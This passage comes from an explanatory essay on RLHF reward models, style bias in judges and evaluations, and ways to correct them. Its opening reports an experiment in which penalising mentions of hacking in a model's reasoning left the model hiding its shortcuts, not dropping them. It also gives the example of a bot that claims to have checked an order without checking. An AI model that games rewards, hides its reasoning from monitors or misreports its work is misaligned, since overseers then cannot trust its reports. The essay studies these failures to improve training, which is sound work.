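| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only a tenth. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have found far fewer of them and concluded that the model was behaving better.

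In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training signal, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra hacking, because hacking can increase during training anyway. The run was also small and not part of any production model's training.

When a reward depends on how a model describes its behaviour, changing the description is often the easiest way to earn it. A model can stop mentioning a shortcut and still benefit from taking it. Similarly, a customer-service bot rewarded for saying it has checked an order can say so without checking. Getting the bot to check requires a reward that depends on a record of the check.

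### Does better style also bring better answers?

Style still has value. Lambert, in *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to his book on RLHF, argues that people underrate it because they think it is superficial. A good retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller. He also says that well-done RLHF raises scores on popular evaluations, and credits the high LMArena ranking of Meta's Llama 3 to a more succinct and clever personality than its rivals had. That example illustrates that voters don't always choose the longer answer.

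Lambert compares how two versions of one model answer the question of what RLHF is. One was trained only on example answers. The other was trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from people's choices without a separate reward model. The first version wrote four paragraphs of prose, and the second wrote a longer answer with numbered points and bold headings. Lambert considers the information similar, but the content changed along with the style, partly for the better. The second answer includes the central idea, missing from the first, that the agent infers a reward from comparisons. But it also presents inverse reinforcement learning, a separate method that infers a person's goals from what they do, as a technique used in RLHF.

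Lambert's claim about evaluations is weaker evidence that RLHF improves content, because many of the evaluations he names measure approval. LMArena counts votes, while AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use a language model as the judge. *Style Outweighs Substance*, an ICLR 2025 paper, reports that the preferences of such judges do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Lambert also criticizes these scores. He mentions a 7-billion-parameter model that outscored GPT-4 on AlpacaEval in April 2024, although no model of that size could match GPT-4 across a broad range of tests at the time.

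An older worry is the alignment tax, a loss of ability at other tasks when training makes a model more agreeable to people. Alibaba's developers reported in 2023 that DPO improved people's ratings of the first Qwen models but lowered benchmark scores. Lambert says that excessive preference training can severely harm mathematics and coding. The trade-off persisted in Olmo 3, a model from 2025. After extensive chat training, its developers chose a saved version that was stronger at mathematics, coding and reasoning over those with the best chat scores.

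The loss in task performance does not seem to be fixed, though. DeepSeek-AI's language reward lowered coding performance a little and mathematics hardly at all. Pronesti and colleagues' reward for good reasoning raised accuracy, although accuracy slipped in longer training. These rewards concern narrower qualities than general agreeableness, but the results suggest that the loss depends on what the style reward measures and how long the policy trains on it. Lambert is right that style and substance can improve together, but only a separate measure of substance can show whether they did.

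### Correcting the judge

The most direct remedy is to stop the reward model from rewarding these cues. Developers can delete training pairs that seem to reward formatting. In the experiment with planted bold text and lists, however, this removed only part of the bias and made the reward model substantially worse on a general test. Two other methods brought the preference for formatted answers close to 50%.

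Corrections can also fail on data unlike the data used to build them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports this failure for a length correction. For one reward model, the correction made the bias worse, raising the correlation between length and score from 0.369 to 0.441. For two others, it made no significant difference.

Successfully correcting one bias may shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a reward model relies on several related cues, correcting for one makes training push harder on the others. The LMArena votes show a simple version of this, with lists having more influence when the formula left out length. A developer who removes the reward for length should therefore check whether lists, emojis or praise become more common after training.

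Penalizing every token is a cruder option. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that a length penalty that is always on can make training on reasoning problems collapse. This might happen because the penalty can make giving up score higher than trying. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, each 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.15, and a hard problem takes 4,000 tokens to attempt and is solved half the time. Trying earns $0.5-0.6=-0.1$ on average, while giving up at once earns 0. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, trying earns $0.5\times(1-0.6)=0.2$ on average, so the model still has a reason to try.

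Evaluations also need to score correctness separately, because controlling for style can't correct for judges' inability to recognize right answers. Suppose a plain model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a chatty one answers 60 correctly. Judges who can't tell which answers are right choose the chatty model 65% of the time because its answers are longer. Controlling for length would reduce that to 50%, making the models appear equally good even though the plain one answered 20 more questions correctly.

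A better test is to mark every answer against a key, which gives 80 and 60 correct answers, and then have judges compare the models only on questions that both answered correctly. There would be 48 such questions if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. If judges still prefer the chatty model on these questions, following that preference doesn't mean giving up accuracy. Showing judges the same correct answer in two formats would be better still, because only the format would differ. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

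Comparing only correct answers likely skews the comparison toward easier questions, since those are the ones both models tend to get right. This matters because people may want a short reply to an easy question but a full explanation of a hard one. Developers can reduce the skew by sampling answers to each hard question until they have two correct ones to compare.

In many conversations, such as one about quitting a job, advice can't be marked simply right or wrong. The GPT-4o update did much of its harm in conversations of this kind. Parts of the advice can still be checked, such as whether it gives the notice period correctly or leaves out an obvious risk. A reviewer with time should look for these faults before anyone votes on which reply was nicer to read.
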